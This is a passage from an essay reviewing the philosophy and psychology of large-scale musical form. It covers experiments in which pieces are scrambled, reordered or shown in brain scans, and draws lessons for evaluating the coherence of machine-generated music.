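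The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the musicologist Erkki Huovinen with reviving the debate in 2013 and attempting a synthesis. Huovinen argues that Levinson's concessions amount to a qualified architectonicism. He also objects that Levinson ties both understanding and value to how convincing the music sounds, which makes it hard to see how anyone could understand music without valuing it. Evaluators need to keep understanding and value separate, because a listener may follow a dull generated piece perfectly well.

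### Understanding as a grasp of relations

The epistemologist Jonathan Kvanvig argues in *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding* (2003) that understanding requires a grasp of the explanatory and other connections within a body of information, whereas knowledge can come one fact at a time. A student might know the date of every battle in a war without understanding the war, because the student cannot say how one event led to another. Catherine Elgin also holds that understanding applies primarily to a whole subject, and only derivatively to single statements about it. Kvanvig thinks that the central beliefs must be true, but Elgin allows for useful idealizations, such as the ideal gas of physics.

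This account seems to favour Kivy, but it sets no minimum distance between the related parts. Levinson's listener also grasps relations, though only between neighbouring bits of music. The account supports Kivy's architectonicism only where distant relations explain something that nearby ones do not.

How much of a piece a listener needs to grasp to understand it depends on the piece. In K. 310, Mozart rewrote the passage before the second theme's return because the music had to reach the home key, a reason the neighbouring bars do not reveal. Someone who follows every transition knows how the music goes, but not why that passage changed. A strophic song such as "Blue Suede Shoes" raises few questions of this kind, and a listener who understands one verse understands most of its form.

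It is also unclear how well the account applies to music. Kvanvig and Elgin write mainly about subjects such as history and science, where people can show their understanding by explaining things. It is debatable whether the ability to hum a theme and sense how it continues counts as a grasp of relations.

### Product, producer and judge

An evaluator interested in global coherence might measure three different things: whether the work is coherent, whether its producer represented the whole while making it, and whether a judge can perceive the coherence. Concatenationism is a theory about judges, so it does not imply that composers work without a plan or that a finished score has no large-scale structure. Schenker, quoted by London, claimed that great composers, unlike performers and listeners, experienced even their longest works as wholes.

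The ending of K. 310's first movement shows how each can occur without the others. Coherence here means only that the movement ends in A minor, its home key.

Suppose a program that remembers only the last ten chords writes the second half of the movement and, by luck, ends it in A minor, the home key. The program has no record of the home key, and the only listener has lost track of it. The movement is coherent, but neither the program nor the listener grasps that it is.

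Now suppose a composer plans the return to A minor and writes it out correctly, but the printer repeats the exposition's pages by mistake. The music ends in C major and the same listener notices nothing, so this time only the composer grasps the whole piece.

Finally, suppose the program tries again and ends in C major, but the listener judging it has a good memory for keys and hears that the movement has not returned to its home key. In this case, only the listener is keeping track of the key.

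| Case | Product ends in the home key | Producer keeps track of the home key | Judge can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky program | Yes | No | No |
| Misprinted score | No | Yes | No |
| Unlucky program, attentive listener | No | No | Yes |

One good piece is therefore weak evidence about the program that wrote it. Repeated trials give stronger evidence. If the program has a 30% chance of returning to the home key each time, it will do so ten times in a row only about six times in a million. A long run of successes would rule out luck, but the program might still be storing only a label for the home key. To find out whether it represents the rest of the form, we would have to test its internal representation of the piece.

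Judges need testing as well. Before asking them about a generated piece, an evaluator can play them both endings of the Mozart movement, one in A minor and one in C major. If the judges find the two endings equally satisfactory, their approval of the generated piece is no evidence that it returned to its home key.

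## What listeners notice when a piece is put in the wrong order

In 1987 the musicologist Nicholas Cook ran an experiment similar to the test with two endings. He took six excerpts of classical piano music, lasting from about 30 seconds to six minutes, and made a second version of each by moving the latter half into another key, so that it no longer ended in the key in which it began. Beginning music students compared the versions for expressiveness, coherence, pleasure and sense of completion. According to Tillmann and Bigand, ending in a different key affected the students' judgments only for the shortest excerpt, and only their judgments of coherence and completion.

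*Memory of a Tonal Center After Modulation* (Farbood, 2016) notes that the key in this excerpt changed suddenly, exactly halfway through. The students had heard only about 15 seconds of the new key when the music stopped, which fits Farbood's finding that listeners retain a key for 15 to 20 seconds after the key changes. But a sudden key change is also a local event, and the students may have marked the excerpt down for the change itself. Even Cook's one positive result is therefore weak evidence that they noticed the excerpt didn't end in its home key.

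### Asking about the key directly

People can notice that a piece ends in the wrong key without liking it any less. Marvin and Brinkman (1997), in *The perception of tonal closure by skilled musicians*, object that studies like Cook's don't separate aesthetic responses from judgments of structure. They asked 36 trained musicians directly whether each of twelve recorded excerpts ended in the key it began in. The excerpts lasted less than two minutes, and the musicians answered correctly 64% of the time.

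Some excerpts stayed in one key, some moved to the dominant and some moved to another key. If there were four of each, a person who answered "different" every time would score 67% without listening, so accuracy on the excerpts that stayed in one key matters more than the overall figure.

Theorists and musicologists scored 71%, performers 61% and composers 48%. The full report, *The Effect of Modulation and Formal Manipulation on Perception of Tonic Closure* (1999), concludes that music academics were more accurate than other musicians. The 1997 abstract, apparently based on the same data, reports that scholars and performers did equally well, and that years of theory training had an effect instead. With 36 people split into three groups, neither conclusion is secure.

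In a second experiment, Marvin and Brinkman rearranged six keyboard pieces by Handel, each about a minute long. They divided each piece into four parts, ABCD, and reordered them as CDAB, DCAB or DCBA. Another 33 musicians heard the originals and some of the variants, and generally found both normal for the style. Their accuracy on the question about matching keys fell to 55%, no better than chance, but they could tell whether a piece ended in its home key.

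A listener can judge an ending from its last few seconds, which reconciles these two seemingly contradictory results. Handel wrote part D to close the piece and part B to lead on to something else, so CDAB may sound unfinished even to someone who has forgotten how it began. When a variant begins and ends in the dominant, the same cue misleads listeners who are asked whether the two keys match, because the ending sounds wrong even though the keys are the same. Marvin and Brinkman suspected that the musicians had relied on misleading cues of this sort, or had never identified the opening key.

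### How scrambling works

Rearranging Handel's phrases is a mild form of scrambling, in which an experimenter cuts a work into segments and reorders them. Scrambling preserves the structure within each segment but destroys longer structure, so segment length determines the timescale the experiment tests.

The division is gradual. If every segment lasts L seconds, two moments originally d seconds apart fall inside the same segment with probability 1 − d/L, for d less than L. Six-second segments therefore preserve 83% of the relations between moments one second apart and half of those between moments three seconds apart. Relations over six seconds or more survive only where the new order preserves them by chance. A six-second scramble thus damages some local structure too, especially around the cuts.

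The main practical problem is that listeners may hear the cuts. If the loudness jumps or the beat becomes uneven where two segments meet, a listener can reject the scrambled version without any sense of its form, and the experiment tests whether people can hear bad editing. Experimenters try to prevent this by cutting at the ends of phrases and choosing an order in which each segment leads smoothly into the next. They can also keep the first and last segments in place, so that the piece still starts and stops properly. In a successful scramble, as in the sixteen pieces made from A and B, every join is smooth and only the arrangement differs.

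### Reordering movements, variations and sections

The psychologist Vladimir Konečni and colleagues began by reordering very large segments. In 1984 Konečni played the movements of a Beethoven sonata in altered orders and found no effect on enjoyment. In 1985 Gotlieb and Konečni shuffled Bach's *Goldberg Variations*. According to a 2004 review by Tillmann and Bigand, listeners rated two of the random orders as highly as Bach's own on scales such as interesting, orderly, pleasant and beautiful. The ratings differed only on a scale from warm to cold.

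The musicologist Batt objected that these segments were too large. Each variation is a complete piece, and shuffling the set leaves all thirty intact. Batt proposed reordering the sections within a single movement, suggested Mozart's Symphony in G minor (K. 550) as an example, and wanted musicians to take part.

Karno and Konečni accepted the criticism and in 1992 reordered the sections of the symphony's first movement. They played the results to people without musical training and then to music students. Some of the reordered versions began and ended in different keys. Neither group rated the original reliably higher for interest, pleasingness, overall structure or desire to own a recording.

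However, all eight averages leaned towards Mozart's order. If order made no difference, each average would be equally likely to lean either way, and eight independent averages would all favour the original only once in 256 experiments. Ratings by the same people on related scales are not independent, so the probability of such agreement by chance is higher than that. Still, a weak preference that the study was too small to confirm would tend to produce a consistent lean like this, which makes the null result less convincing.

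### Playing a piece backwards in six-second chunks

Tillmann and Bigand (1996), in *Does Formal Musical Structure Affect Perception of Musical Expressiveness?*, cut recordings of three pieces into chunks of about six seconds. They chose that length because it is roughly how long people can hold successive sounds together in awareness. The pieces were a Bach gigue, the last movement of a Mozart piano sonata (K. 570) and a gigue by Schoenberg, which has no home key. Each lasted between two and three and a half minutes and yielded 21 to 29 chunks.

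In the reversed version, the chunks played from last to first, but the notes inside each chunk still played forwards. An answering phrase came before the phrase it answered, and a transition came before the theme it was supposed to lead away from. The researchers made the comparison version by joining the same chunks in their original order.

Forty students took part. Most had no musical training, and none had more than four years. Half heard the three original versions, and the other half heard the reversed ones. After listening to all three pieces once, they heard each one again and rated it on 29 scales, including coherence and expressiveness.

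The order of the chunks hardly affected the ratings, which depended mostly on the piece. Differences between the pieces accounted for about 97% of the variance that the experiment could explain. The students judged the Bach and the Mozart coherent and the Schoenberg incoherent, whatever order the chunks were in. Order had a small overall effect only for the Schoenberg. When Tillmann and Bigand tested 27 of the scales separately, order made a significant difference on two. At the usual 5% threshold, 27 tests would produce one or two such results by chance.

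Two features of the design may have made the reversed versions easier to accept. The researchers introduced them as excerpts that might not start or end where the real piece did, which gave students a way to explain anything odd they noticed. They also repeated each piece's final chunk at the end of the reversed version, so it still had a real ending. Handel's rearranged pieces suggest that listeners rely heavily on how a piece ends.

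At the end, the researchers explained the manipulation and asked the students which version they had heard. Answers were correct 77% of the time in the group that heard the originals but only 43% of the time in the group that heard the reversed versions, so 57% of the second group's answers were "original". The first group's score falls short of the almost perfect performance that Lalitte and Bigand later described, and much of it reflects a general tendency to say "original".

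Averaging the two groups' scores cancels out the effect of this tendency. A student who always said "original" would be right every time in one group and wrong every time in the other, for an average of 50%. The actual average was 60%, which suggests that the students had a faint sense of the difference, although with only 20 people in each group the result may be due to chance.

The small groups also limit what the ratings can show. With 20 listeners in each group, a comparison on one scale would detect a true difference of half a standard deviation only about a third of the time. The experiment can rule out the large loss of coherence that many theorists would have predicted from such drastic treatment, but not a modest one. No student heard both versions of a piece, so those who rated the reversed Mozart did so without hearing the original for comparison.

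Reordering affects stories very differently from music. Tillmann and Bigand cite experiments in which reordering the sentences of a narrative made it much harder to understand. Their explanation is that a narrative, unlike music, refers to outside events, which could not have happened in the new order.

### Would more hearings help?

Most of these listeners heard an unfamiliar piece once or twice, so they were not the prepared listeners whose experience matters in Levinson's account.

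Eitan and Granot (2008), in *Growing oranges on Mozart's apple tree*, built hybrids by combining sections from the opening movements of two Mozart piano sonatas, K. 280 and K. 332. Each section served the function its position in the form required, and the overall key plan stayed intact, but the themes came from different works. Listeners with and without musical training rated the originals and the hybrids after a single hearing and again after extended exposure. They showed no significant preference for the originals either time. If anything, musical training tended to increase the preference for the hybrids.

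The experiment casts doubt on the idea that the sections of a masterpiece belong together in a way that listeners value. The hybrids kept the form, including a return in the home key, so the experiment does not test whether listeners would miss that form. A trained listener might reasonably find a hybrid more interesting because it has a greater variety of themes.

### Solving a musical jigsaw puzzle

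Asking people to rebuild a piece avoids some of the weaknesses of ratings, because participants have to think about order and can partly succeed. In a 1998 study, Tillmann, Bigand and Madurell cut minuets only 20 seconds long into sections that ended in different cadences. A participant who understood what each cadence did could work out where its section belonged. According to Tillmann and Bigand, musicians and non-musicians alike recognized how conclusive each cadence sounded on its own, but made more mistakes when the right choice depended on the plan of the whole minuet.

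Granot and Jacoby (2011), in *Musically puzzling I*, set a harder puzzle with no time limit. They divided the first movement of K. 570 into ten sections and asked people with varying amounts of training to arrange them into a logical whole. Ten sections have 3,628,800 possible orders, so almost all answers would be wrong if only perfect solutions counted, and Granot and Jacoby looked for patterns in the wrong answers.

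A simple way to give partial credit is to count the pairs of sections that are in the right order. Ten sections make 45 pairs. An arrangement that swaps two neighbouring sections gets 44 of them right, a complete reversal gets 0, and random arrangements average 22.5. None of these matches Mozart's order, but whoever made the first evidently understood a good deal about it.

Granot and Jacoby used their own distance score and found that the answers did have some overall direction. Listeners showed some sensitivity to the plan ABA′, in which an unstable middle separates an opening from its varied return. They grouped the sections of the development together and put them in the right part of the piece, perhaps because those sections sound tense. They also recognized gestures that open or close a piece, and sections with similar themes. But they showed no sensitivity to the large-scale plan of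 keys. In *Musically puzzling II* (2012), a new group produced similar patterns with eight segments of a Haydn sonata in E minor.

The experiments on themes and keys so far favour Levinson over Kivy on how a return sounds to a listener. Listeners who used thematic similarity but ignored the overall harmony would find a returning theme familiar, but might accept it in the wrong key. If so, many people would be content with the faulty copy of Mozart's sonata K. 310 that ends in C major.

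It is harder to tell which side sensitivity to ABA′ supports. A person solving a puzzle can compare sections directly and reason about which comes first, as someone might sort the shuffled pages of a letter by looking for the one that begins "Dear Sir". Success shows that the sections contain clues to their order, but not that people notice those clues when the music plays once from beginning to end.

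### Searching for bad joins

Lalitte and Bigand's experiment dealt with several of the earlier problems. They used the first three minutes of three popular pieces (rock, jazz and world music) and three works of contemporary art music, by Ligeti, Xenakis and Leroux. They cut each excerpt into 28 or 29 chunks, averaging about six seconds, and shuffled all but the first and last. No chunk followed its original neighbour, and the new joins kept the beat and metre steady and avoided obvious dissonance. The listeners were 20 conservatory students close to their final diploma and 20 psychology students without musical training. Everyone heard the original and shuffled versions of every piece, separated by other music.

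A cover story gave the listeners a reason to care about order. They were told that two sound engineers, one much more expert in music than the other, had each tried to reassemble the pieces from their parts. While the music played, they pressed a key whenever they heard an incoherent join. Afterwards they said how much they liked the piece and which engineer they thought had edited it.

Listeners pressed the key for only 17% of the possible bad joins in popular music and about 13% in contemporary music. Even these figures overstate how well they detected bad joins, because they also reported some in the originals, which had none.

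| Listeners and music | Average reports, original | Average reports, scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, popular | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Musicians, popular | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| Untrained, contemporary | 3.6 | 4.9 |
| Musicians, contemporary | 1.4 | 2.6 |

If listeners raised the same number of false alarms in the scrambled versions, they actually detected only about 10% of the bad joins in popular music and 4% in contemporary music. In a three-minute popular piece, that is about three of the 28 joins.

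Listeners did better when judging whether the engineer was experienced. Untrained listeners attributed 17% of the original popular pieces and 47% of the scrambled ones to the inexperienced engineer, compared with 32% and 73% for musicians. In contemporary music, the rate rose from 52% for originals to 75% for scrambles among untrained listeners, and from 22% to 48% among musicians. If "experienced" is counted as correct for an original and "inexperienced" for a scramble, listeners were right about 65% of the time overall. They evidently sensed that something was wrong with a piece even when they could not say where.

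Lalitte and Bigand call this a moderate sensitivity to large-scale structure, and it is better evidence than the earlier null results. The difference from 1996 may be due more to having a specific fault to listen for than to hearing both versions, since people who heard the original first did not clearly do better.

It is less clear whether the listeners were responding to form. Some of the joins they detected most often had sudden changes in loudness, instrumental colour or tempo, which are local faults the editing had failed to remove. Others interrupted a chord progression or introduced an idea that clashed with the one before. A person could notice all of these by comparing the few seconds on either side of the join. Only one fault on the researchers' list, a development that arrives too early, clearly requires the listener to follow a longer stretch of the piece. The contemporary pieces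 had a larger share of surface faults, so their results are weaker evidence about form.

### Shorter segments

Results from six-second chunks don't show how much music people need to hear before a passage sounds right. Kim, Müllensiefen and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Temporal Structure Perception in Tonal and Atonal Music* using quilting. An algorithm cuts a recording into segments of equal length and searches for an order in which the sound changes as little as possible at the joins. They applied it to solo violin music by Bach and, for comparison, to a sonata by Ernst Krenek that has no home key. They used seven segment lengths, doubling from 60 milliseconds to 3.84 seconds.

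Online listeners rated how natural each clip sounded on a scale from 0 to 10. For each listener, Kim and colleagues fitted a line that rises and then goes flat:

rating = a(x − b) + c if x < b, and rating = c if x ≥ b.

Here x is the step on the scale of segment lengths, which runs from 60 milliseconds (step 1) to 3.84 seconds (step 7). The line rises with slope a until step b, where it goes flat at level c. In the first experiment, the averages for Bach were a = 1.03, b = 5.69 and c = 7.65. A listener with these values would give 240-millisecond segments (step 3) a rating of 7.65 − 1.03 × 2.69, or about 4.9. The line goes flat at 60 × 2^4.69 milliseconds, or about 1.5 seconds, and making the segments longer than that did not make the music sound more natural.

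The other experiments with music gave similar values.

| Experiment | Listeners analysed | Bach levels off at | Krenek levels off at |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 103 | 1.5 s | 1.2 s |
| Second, same clips | 94 | 1.2 s | 1.2 s |
| Third, new clips | 108 | 1.3 s | 1.9 s |
| Fifth, musicians | 19 | 1.7 s | 1.2 s |

Bach's music reached a level 1.5 to 2.1 points higher than Krenek's in all four music experiments. The remaining experiment brought back earlier participants to rate scrambled speech, so the total of 487 participants across the five experiments counts some people more than once. It also includes people whom the researchers later excluded. The music analyses used 324 listeners, far more than any of the older studies had.

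The listeners, who knew no Korean, rated scrambled Korean speech as more natural than scrambled English speech. Their ratings levelled off at 7.4 for Korean and 6.7 for English. Kim and colleagues suggest that the listeners were more sensitive to disruptions in their own language. An evaluator who cannot follow the content of an output may likewise overrate its coherence.

Every clip in this study lasted 11.52 seconds, too short to contain a return after a contrasting section in most music, so the results don't rule out that structure beyond 1.5 seconds matters. Longer segments also meant fewer joins, with 191 in a clip made of 60-millisecond segments and two in one made of 3.84-second segments. Part of the rise in naturalness may therefore come from having fewer joins, even though the algorithm made each one as smooth as it could. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that "natural" may have meant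 several things to their listeners, including sound quality, and that longer contexts may have effects their experiments could not detect.

The study does show that listeners need little intact music to find a short clip natural. A generative model that kept music in order for only a second or two at a time, and joined those stretches smoothly, could probably do well in a test that asked how natural ten-second clips sounded.

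### What a rating of quality can reveal about form

A liking rating reflects everything that makes music attractive, and most of that is present within a few seconds. In Lalitte and Bigand's experiment, scrambling popular music reduced liking only from 14.2 to 13.3 out of 20 among untrained listeners and from 13.2 to 11.6 among musicians. It did not reduce liking for contemporary music. The differences between pieces were larger than the effect of scrambling. Untrained listeners gave the scrambled version of Joe Satriani's "Down Down Down" 15.0 and an intact performance of Duke Ellington's "In a Sentimental Mood" 12.1, so ranking these two recordings by liking would put the less organized one first.

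The same thing can happen when an evaluator compares two music models by average rating. If one model's music sounds more appealing and the other's has better form, the first can easily get the higher rating. Adding listeners makes the averages more precise but does not separate the two qualities.

Comparing a piece with a scrambled copy of itself does help, because both versions contain the same sounds. Suppose listeners rate a well-organized human piece 14 intact and 12 scrambled, and rate a generated piece 14 both times. The intact pieces are equally good by the usual measure. But scrambling lowered only the human piece's rating, which suggests that order matters less in the generated piece, at least beyond the length of a segment. If the human piece had also scored 14 both times, the ratings would provide no evidence about the form of either piece.

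The joins in the original and reordered versions have to be of equal quality. If a generated piece has uneven loudness, reordering it would create bumpy joins that lower its ratings, which could make the piece appear to have more form than it does. A drop in ratings is therefore more convincing if it remains among listeners who could not point to a particular bad join.

Even a well-run comparison measures only how much order matters to the listeners, and order matters less in some forms than in others. The verses of a strophic song, for example, all share the same music, so a listener who does not follow the words has no reason to prefer one order. If a generated piece sounds just as good scrambled, it may wander or it may repeat itself. To find out which, the evaluator has to ask listeners about the form directly or examine the piece.

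## Memory, prediction and brain recordings with reordered music

A listener who finds a scrambled piece as pleasant as the original may still remember it less well or have more trouble guessing how it continues. Experiments on memory and prediction can reveal such effects even if the listener notices nothing odd, because their questions have right and wrong answers.

The first experiments of this kind found little effect of order. Tillmann and Bigand describe one by Bigand, Poulin, Dowling and others, who joined excerpts of a piece in either a coherent or an incoherent order to make about a minute and a half of music. Listeners were then given a list that included new excerpts and tried to pick out the ones they had heard. They wrongly picked new excerpts by the same composers more often than completely new music, so they had retained something of the style. But hearing the excerpts in a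 coherent order did not improve their memory.

However, listeners can remember an excerpt on its own, just as a reader can recognize a page from a novel without remembering what came before it. A more sensitive test needs a task in which the surrounding music helps the listener.

### Finding an excerpt in a shuffled minuet

In *Influence of Global Structure on Musical Target Detection and Recognition*, Tillmann and Bigand (1998) borrowed a method from vision research in which people search for an object in a cut-up, rearranged photograph. They shuffled eight minuets, each 16 bars and 20 seconds long, in chunks of four bars (5 seconds), two bars (2.5 seconds) or one bar (1.25 seconds).

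In the first experiment, 34 students heard a two-bar excerpt twice and then pressed a button when they heard it in the minuet. Shuffling the minuet in chunks of four or two bars made no reliable difference. Only shuffling it in one-bar chunks made them slower and less accurate, and the length of the excerpt's first note predicted their response times better than the amount of shuffling did. In a second experiment, the chunks stayed in order but moved to different keys. Even changing the key almost every bar had no effect.

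This task requires little context. Someone who has just memorized two bars can listen for them, much as one can scan a shuffled document for a name. Another experiment reversed the procedure, so that 30 students heard the minuet first and then said whether a short excerpt had been in it. Half of the excerpts were foils, which the researchers made by playing the real excerpt's notes backwards and adjusting the rhythm until it sounded plausible.

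Shuffling did not affect how well the students recognized real excerpts, but it made the foils harder to reject. In the last experiment, 26 new participants each heard a given minuet in only one version, and shuffling two-bar chunks was enough to cause this difficulty, even for musicians. Tillmann and Bigand suggest that a real excerpt quickly feels familiar, whereas rejecting a plausible foil requires searching memory, which is easier if the memory is well organized. They call the effects weak, but an experiment that tested only real excerpts would have missed them.

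Performance tests can also miss differences that show up in listeners' ratings. People usually judge a chord faster when it fits the harmony before it, even when asked only whether the chord is in tune. Tillmann and Bigand (2001), in *Global context effect in normal and scrambled musical sequences*, scrambled sequences by moving chords in groups of two or four. Listeners rated the coherence of the normal and scrambled sequences differently, but scrambling did not reduce the speed advantage for a fitting chord. In their simulations, expectations build up in short-term memory as the chords go by, so the same chords in a different order can leave similar expectations. The evidence on this point is mixed, since Bigand, Madurell and colleagues (1999), in *Effect of global structure and temporal organization on chord processing*, found that a sequence's organization in time did affect how people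 processed a chord.

### Remembering and predicting Tchaikovsky

*Listeners Systematically Integrate Hierarchical Tonal Context, Regardless of Musical Training* (Cassano-Coleman, Izen and Piazza, 2026) gives much stronger evidence that order matters. Its four experiments used piano pieces from Tchaikovsky's *Album for the Young*, scrambled every one, two or eight bars. The researchers reordered the composition instead of cutting up a recording, and kept the tempo, loudness and piano sound constant. This avoided the sudden changes in loudness and tone that made some of the joins noticeable in Lalitte and Bigand's experiment. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Even Nonmusicians Pick Up on Music's Context*, Cassano-Coleman says that the scrambled music sounds smooth but doesn't make sense.

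The first experiment tested memory in 108 adults. Half were musicians with at least five years of training, and half had no training. As Dolan (2026) explains in *Your brain might understand music theory better than you think*, participants heard a 16-second prompt and, after a short delay, had 1.5 seconds to say which of two clips had been in it. Both groups did better when the prompt contained longer intact stretches. The musicians scored higher overall, but additional context improved both groups' scores at the same rate.

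The second experiment, with another 108 adults, tested prediction. After a 14-second prompt, participants chose which of two clips should come next. Accuracy again rose with the length of the intact stretches, and this time the musicians did no better than the nonmusicians.

The prediction task comes close to measuring the ability to sense how a passage might continue, which Levinson counts as part of basic musical understanding. People without training have this ability, as he would expect. But it depends on more than the last few notes, so following music from moment to moment involves combining information over a longer stretch.

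The length of that stretch is uncertain. Cassano-Coleman told the Association for Psychological Science that listeners use "the whole 16 seconds". If each bar lasted two seconds, as in a later experiment with the same stimuli, the two-bar version kept four-second stretches intact and the eight-bar version kept sixteen-second stretches intact. But someone who could combine only eight seconds of music would also do better with the eight-bar version, because it preserves relations of five to eight seconds that the two-bar version destroys. The results therefore show that context beyond about four seconds helps, but not that listeners use all sixteen. Testing a version scrambled every four bars would narrow the range.

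It is also unclear which aspect of the music helped. In the University of Rochester's *Are humans predisposed to understand the complexities of music?*, Piazza concludes that people without training learn tonal patterns such as cadences by listening to music throughout their lives. Scrambling bars disrupts harmony, but it also breaks up melodies and rhythms that can help people remember a passage or guess what follows. Checks by Cassano-Coleman and colleagues indicated that simple changes in pitch height and rhythmic speed did not explain where people heard boundaries, but these checks cannot separate melody from harmony. Moving chunks to new keys, as Tillmann and Bigand did with the minuets, comes closer to isolating the effect of key, and the key changes made no difference in their detection task.

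### Hearing boundaries and naming the scramble

In the third experiment, 95 adults listened to one-minute pieces and pressed the spacebar whenever they heard a meaningful change. They pressed it more often when the music was more heavily scrambled, and tended to press it where reordered segments met. In the intact music, both musicians and nonmusicians marked eight-bar phrases. Musicians also responded to 16-bar groups of phrases, but nonmusicians mostly did not. At two seconds per bar, these groups last 32 seconds, the longest structure for which the four experiments provide evidence.

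In the fourth experiment, 108 participants from the first two experiments judged whether a one-minute piece was intact or scrambled every one, two or eight bars. Musicians were more accurate than non-musicians, and both groups did worst on the intact and one-bar versions and best on the two-bar and eight-bar versions. Perhaps the versions at the extremes were hard to recognize, but people who are unsure also tend to avoid the ends of a scale, which would produce the same pattern.

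Training thus made more difference when people had to label the structure than when they could use it without labeling it. Tillmann and Bigand compare untrained listeners to children who can hear a mistake in their native language but can't name the rule. An examiner who relied on a test of grammar rules would underestimate how much these children know.

### Comparing responses across brains

Brain recordings do not require listeners to answer questions. Farbood, Heeger and colleagues (2015), in *The neural processing of hierarchical structure in music and speech*, used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow brain activity. They analysed recordings from 18 experienced pianists, who heard the first four and a quarter minutes of the last movement of Brahms's First Piano Concerto in its original form, backwards, and scrambled in segments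 averaging 1.3 seconds (one bar), 6.3 seconds (a phrase) or 38 seconds (a section).

The researchers measured inter-subject correlation, which is how closely activity in the same part of the brain rises and falls together in different people. For each small volume of brain, they correlated one pianist's signal with the average signal of the others. Everyone heard the same scrambled versions, so a region that responds only to the sound of the moment should behave similarly in every listener, even when the music plays backwards. But if a region relates each moment to the previous half minute, it should behave similarly only when listeners make similar sense of that half minute. If scrambling prevents this, the correlation in that region falls.

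For example, suppose half of the variation in each listener's signal is shared by all listeners and half is unique to that listener. The correlation between any two listeners is then 0.5. If scrambling halves the shared variation and leaves the rest unchanged, the correlation falls to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.5), or about 0.33.

Farbood and colleagues found a progression from regions that responded reliably to everything to regions that did so only for the original.

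| Least intact version with reliable responses | Examples of regions |
|---|---|
| Backwards music | Early auditory cortex |
| Phrases in scrambled order | Middle of the superior temporal gyrus, near the auditory cortex |
| Sections in scrambled order | Further along the temporal lobe, right inferior frontal gyrus |
| Original only | Right middle frontal gyrus, left precuneus |

The result surprised the researchers, who had expected little or no difference beyond a few seconds. They concluded that some brain regions process musical structure over minutes. An earlier experiment with a spoken story had found a similar progression, but in regions that only partly overlapped with these.

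The evidence for structure over minutes depends on comparing the original with the scrambled sections, but this comparison is flawed because the pianists always heard the original first in the round that was analysed. They listened to the set of versions twice, and the researchers analysed only the first round because responses were more consistent in it. The pianists may have responded more consistently to the original partly because they were fresh. The order of the three scrambled versions varied from person to person, so this problem does not affect the contrast between phrases and sections. That contrast suggests that some regions use context longer than 6 seconds, up to about 38, although this result depends on which regions passed a statistical threshold in each version.

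The recording creates another difficulty. Farbood and colleagues evened out the loudness and smoothed the edits, but the performance also varied in tempo and tone, and scrambling turned gradual changes into sudden ones. These jumps might have made listeners' responses less alike by distracting them, or more alike by startling everyone at the same moment, so it is hard to say which way they biased the results.

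### Playing scrambled music in a scanner

In *Hierarchical neural integration of musical structure during expert performance*, Williams, Iordan and colleagues (2026) avoided these jumps by having pianists play the music themselves. Nine experts sight-read Tchaikovsky on a small keyboard inside an fMRI scanner, keeping time with a metronome at two seconds per bar. Four could hear what they played, and the other five played in silence. Each piece lasted four minutes and was either intact or cut into segments of one, two or eight bars and reordered. The pianists played every version three times, in varied orders.

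The effect of scrambling on inter-subject correlation differed significantly between regions (p < 0.001). In motor and premotor cortex, which plan and control movement, the correlation rose steadily as the music became more intact. Activity in auditory, motor and other regions also became more closely coordinated, mainly in the pianists who could hear themselves.

In the hippocampus and the default mode network, a set of regions that also helps people follow long stories, the correlation rose from the two-bar to the eight-bar version and again to the intact one. But it was unexpectedly high for the one-bar version, the most disordered. Williams and colleagues suggest that the pianists concentrated harder on this version as they searched for patterns that weren't there. That is plausible, but if extra attention can raise the correlation for chaotic music, it can also do so for coherent music.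 A high correlation therefore does not by itself show that a region is combining information over time.

The small sample is another reason for caution. Six other pianists had failed to play accurately enough, and the researchers calculated correlations within groups of only four and five. The intact piece was also a medley of sections from the album, so it lacked the kind of overall plan that connects the parts of a sonata movement.

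Even so, the choice of measure mattered, because the brain scans showed an effect of order that the interviews and accuracy scores did not. After the session, none of the nine pianists guessed that they had been playing a real piece in scrambled order. One or two thought the music was supposed to sound weird or that scientists had composed it badly. Scrambling had no significant effect on how accurately they played, perhaps because an expert sight-reader can play each bar from the page without relying on the bars before it.

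### Why opinions and performance disagree

Farbood and colleagues attributed the difference between their results and those of earlier behavioural studies to the style of the music. The Brahms has dramatic shifts in texture and loudness, which may make its large-scale form easier to follow than that of a Baroque or Classical piece. But Cassano-Coleman and colleagues found clear effects in Tchaikovsky with no changes in loudness, so style cannot be the whole explanation.

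Over stretches of about 4 to 16 seconds, the task seems to matter more. In the rating studies, a few seconds of intact music seemed enough for listeners to find it coherent or natural, whereas in the Tchaikovsky experiments longer context still improved memory and prediction. These results are compatible, because a listener can be satisfied with a passage and still need more context to predict what follows. Small samples may also explain some of the older null results.

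The findings hardly conflict over longer stretches of music. The studies in which listeners accepted reordered sections of a symphony, or failed to notice a change of key, mostly involved structure lasting from half a minute to several minutes, which is longer than anything the memory and prediction experiments tested. The second theme's return in Mozart's K. 310 spans about eighty bars, ten times the length of the longest segments in the scrambled Tchaikovsky. The memory and prediction results therefore can't show whether listeners use the large-scale plan of a movement, and Levinson, who allows up to 30 seconds for quasi-hearing, could accept all of them.

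Two other studies provide evidence about longer relations. Lalitte and Bigand describe a 1990 study by Clarke and Krumhansl in which people listened to long piano works by Stockhausen and Mozart and then estimated where short excerpts had occurred. Their average estimates correlated with the true positions, so they remembered some of the order of the music. But they could have done this without understanding the form if later excerpts simply felt more recent. Williams and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which Koelsch and others recorded electrical brain activity as people listened to Bach chorales. Musicians and nonmusicians both responded to disrupted long-distance relations even when the neighbouring chords were in order. The disruption resembles the fault in the copied version of K. 310, although a chorale is far shorter than a sonata movement.

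People's opinions may not reveal an ability that shows up in what they can do or in recordings of their brains. Similarly, researchers may find information inside an AI model that its answers do not reveal. But evaluators need a task that requires the ability they want to measure. People can wait for a two-bar excerpt, or play the notes on a page, without a sense of the whole piece.

Researchers can make a prediction test depend on distant context by keeping the most recent music the same, as Bigand, Madurell and colleagues did with chords. Suppose an AABA song stops at the end of its bridge, and listeners choose between two continuations that follow the bridge equally smoothly. One is the opening music, and the other is a new passage in the same style and key. People who heard only the bridge have to guess, so about half should choose the opening music. If 80% of those who heard the song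 from the start choose it, they are using something from before the bridge. A generated piece that wanders would not give listeners this advantage, even if each passage sounded pleasant.

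## Blind listening tests of machine-made music

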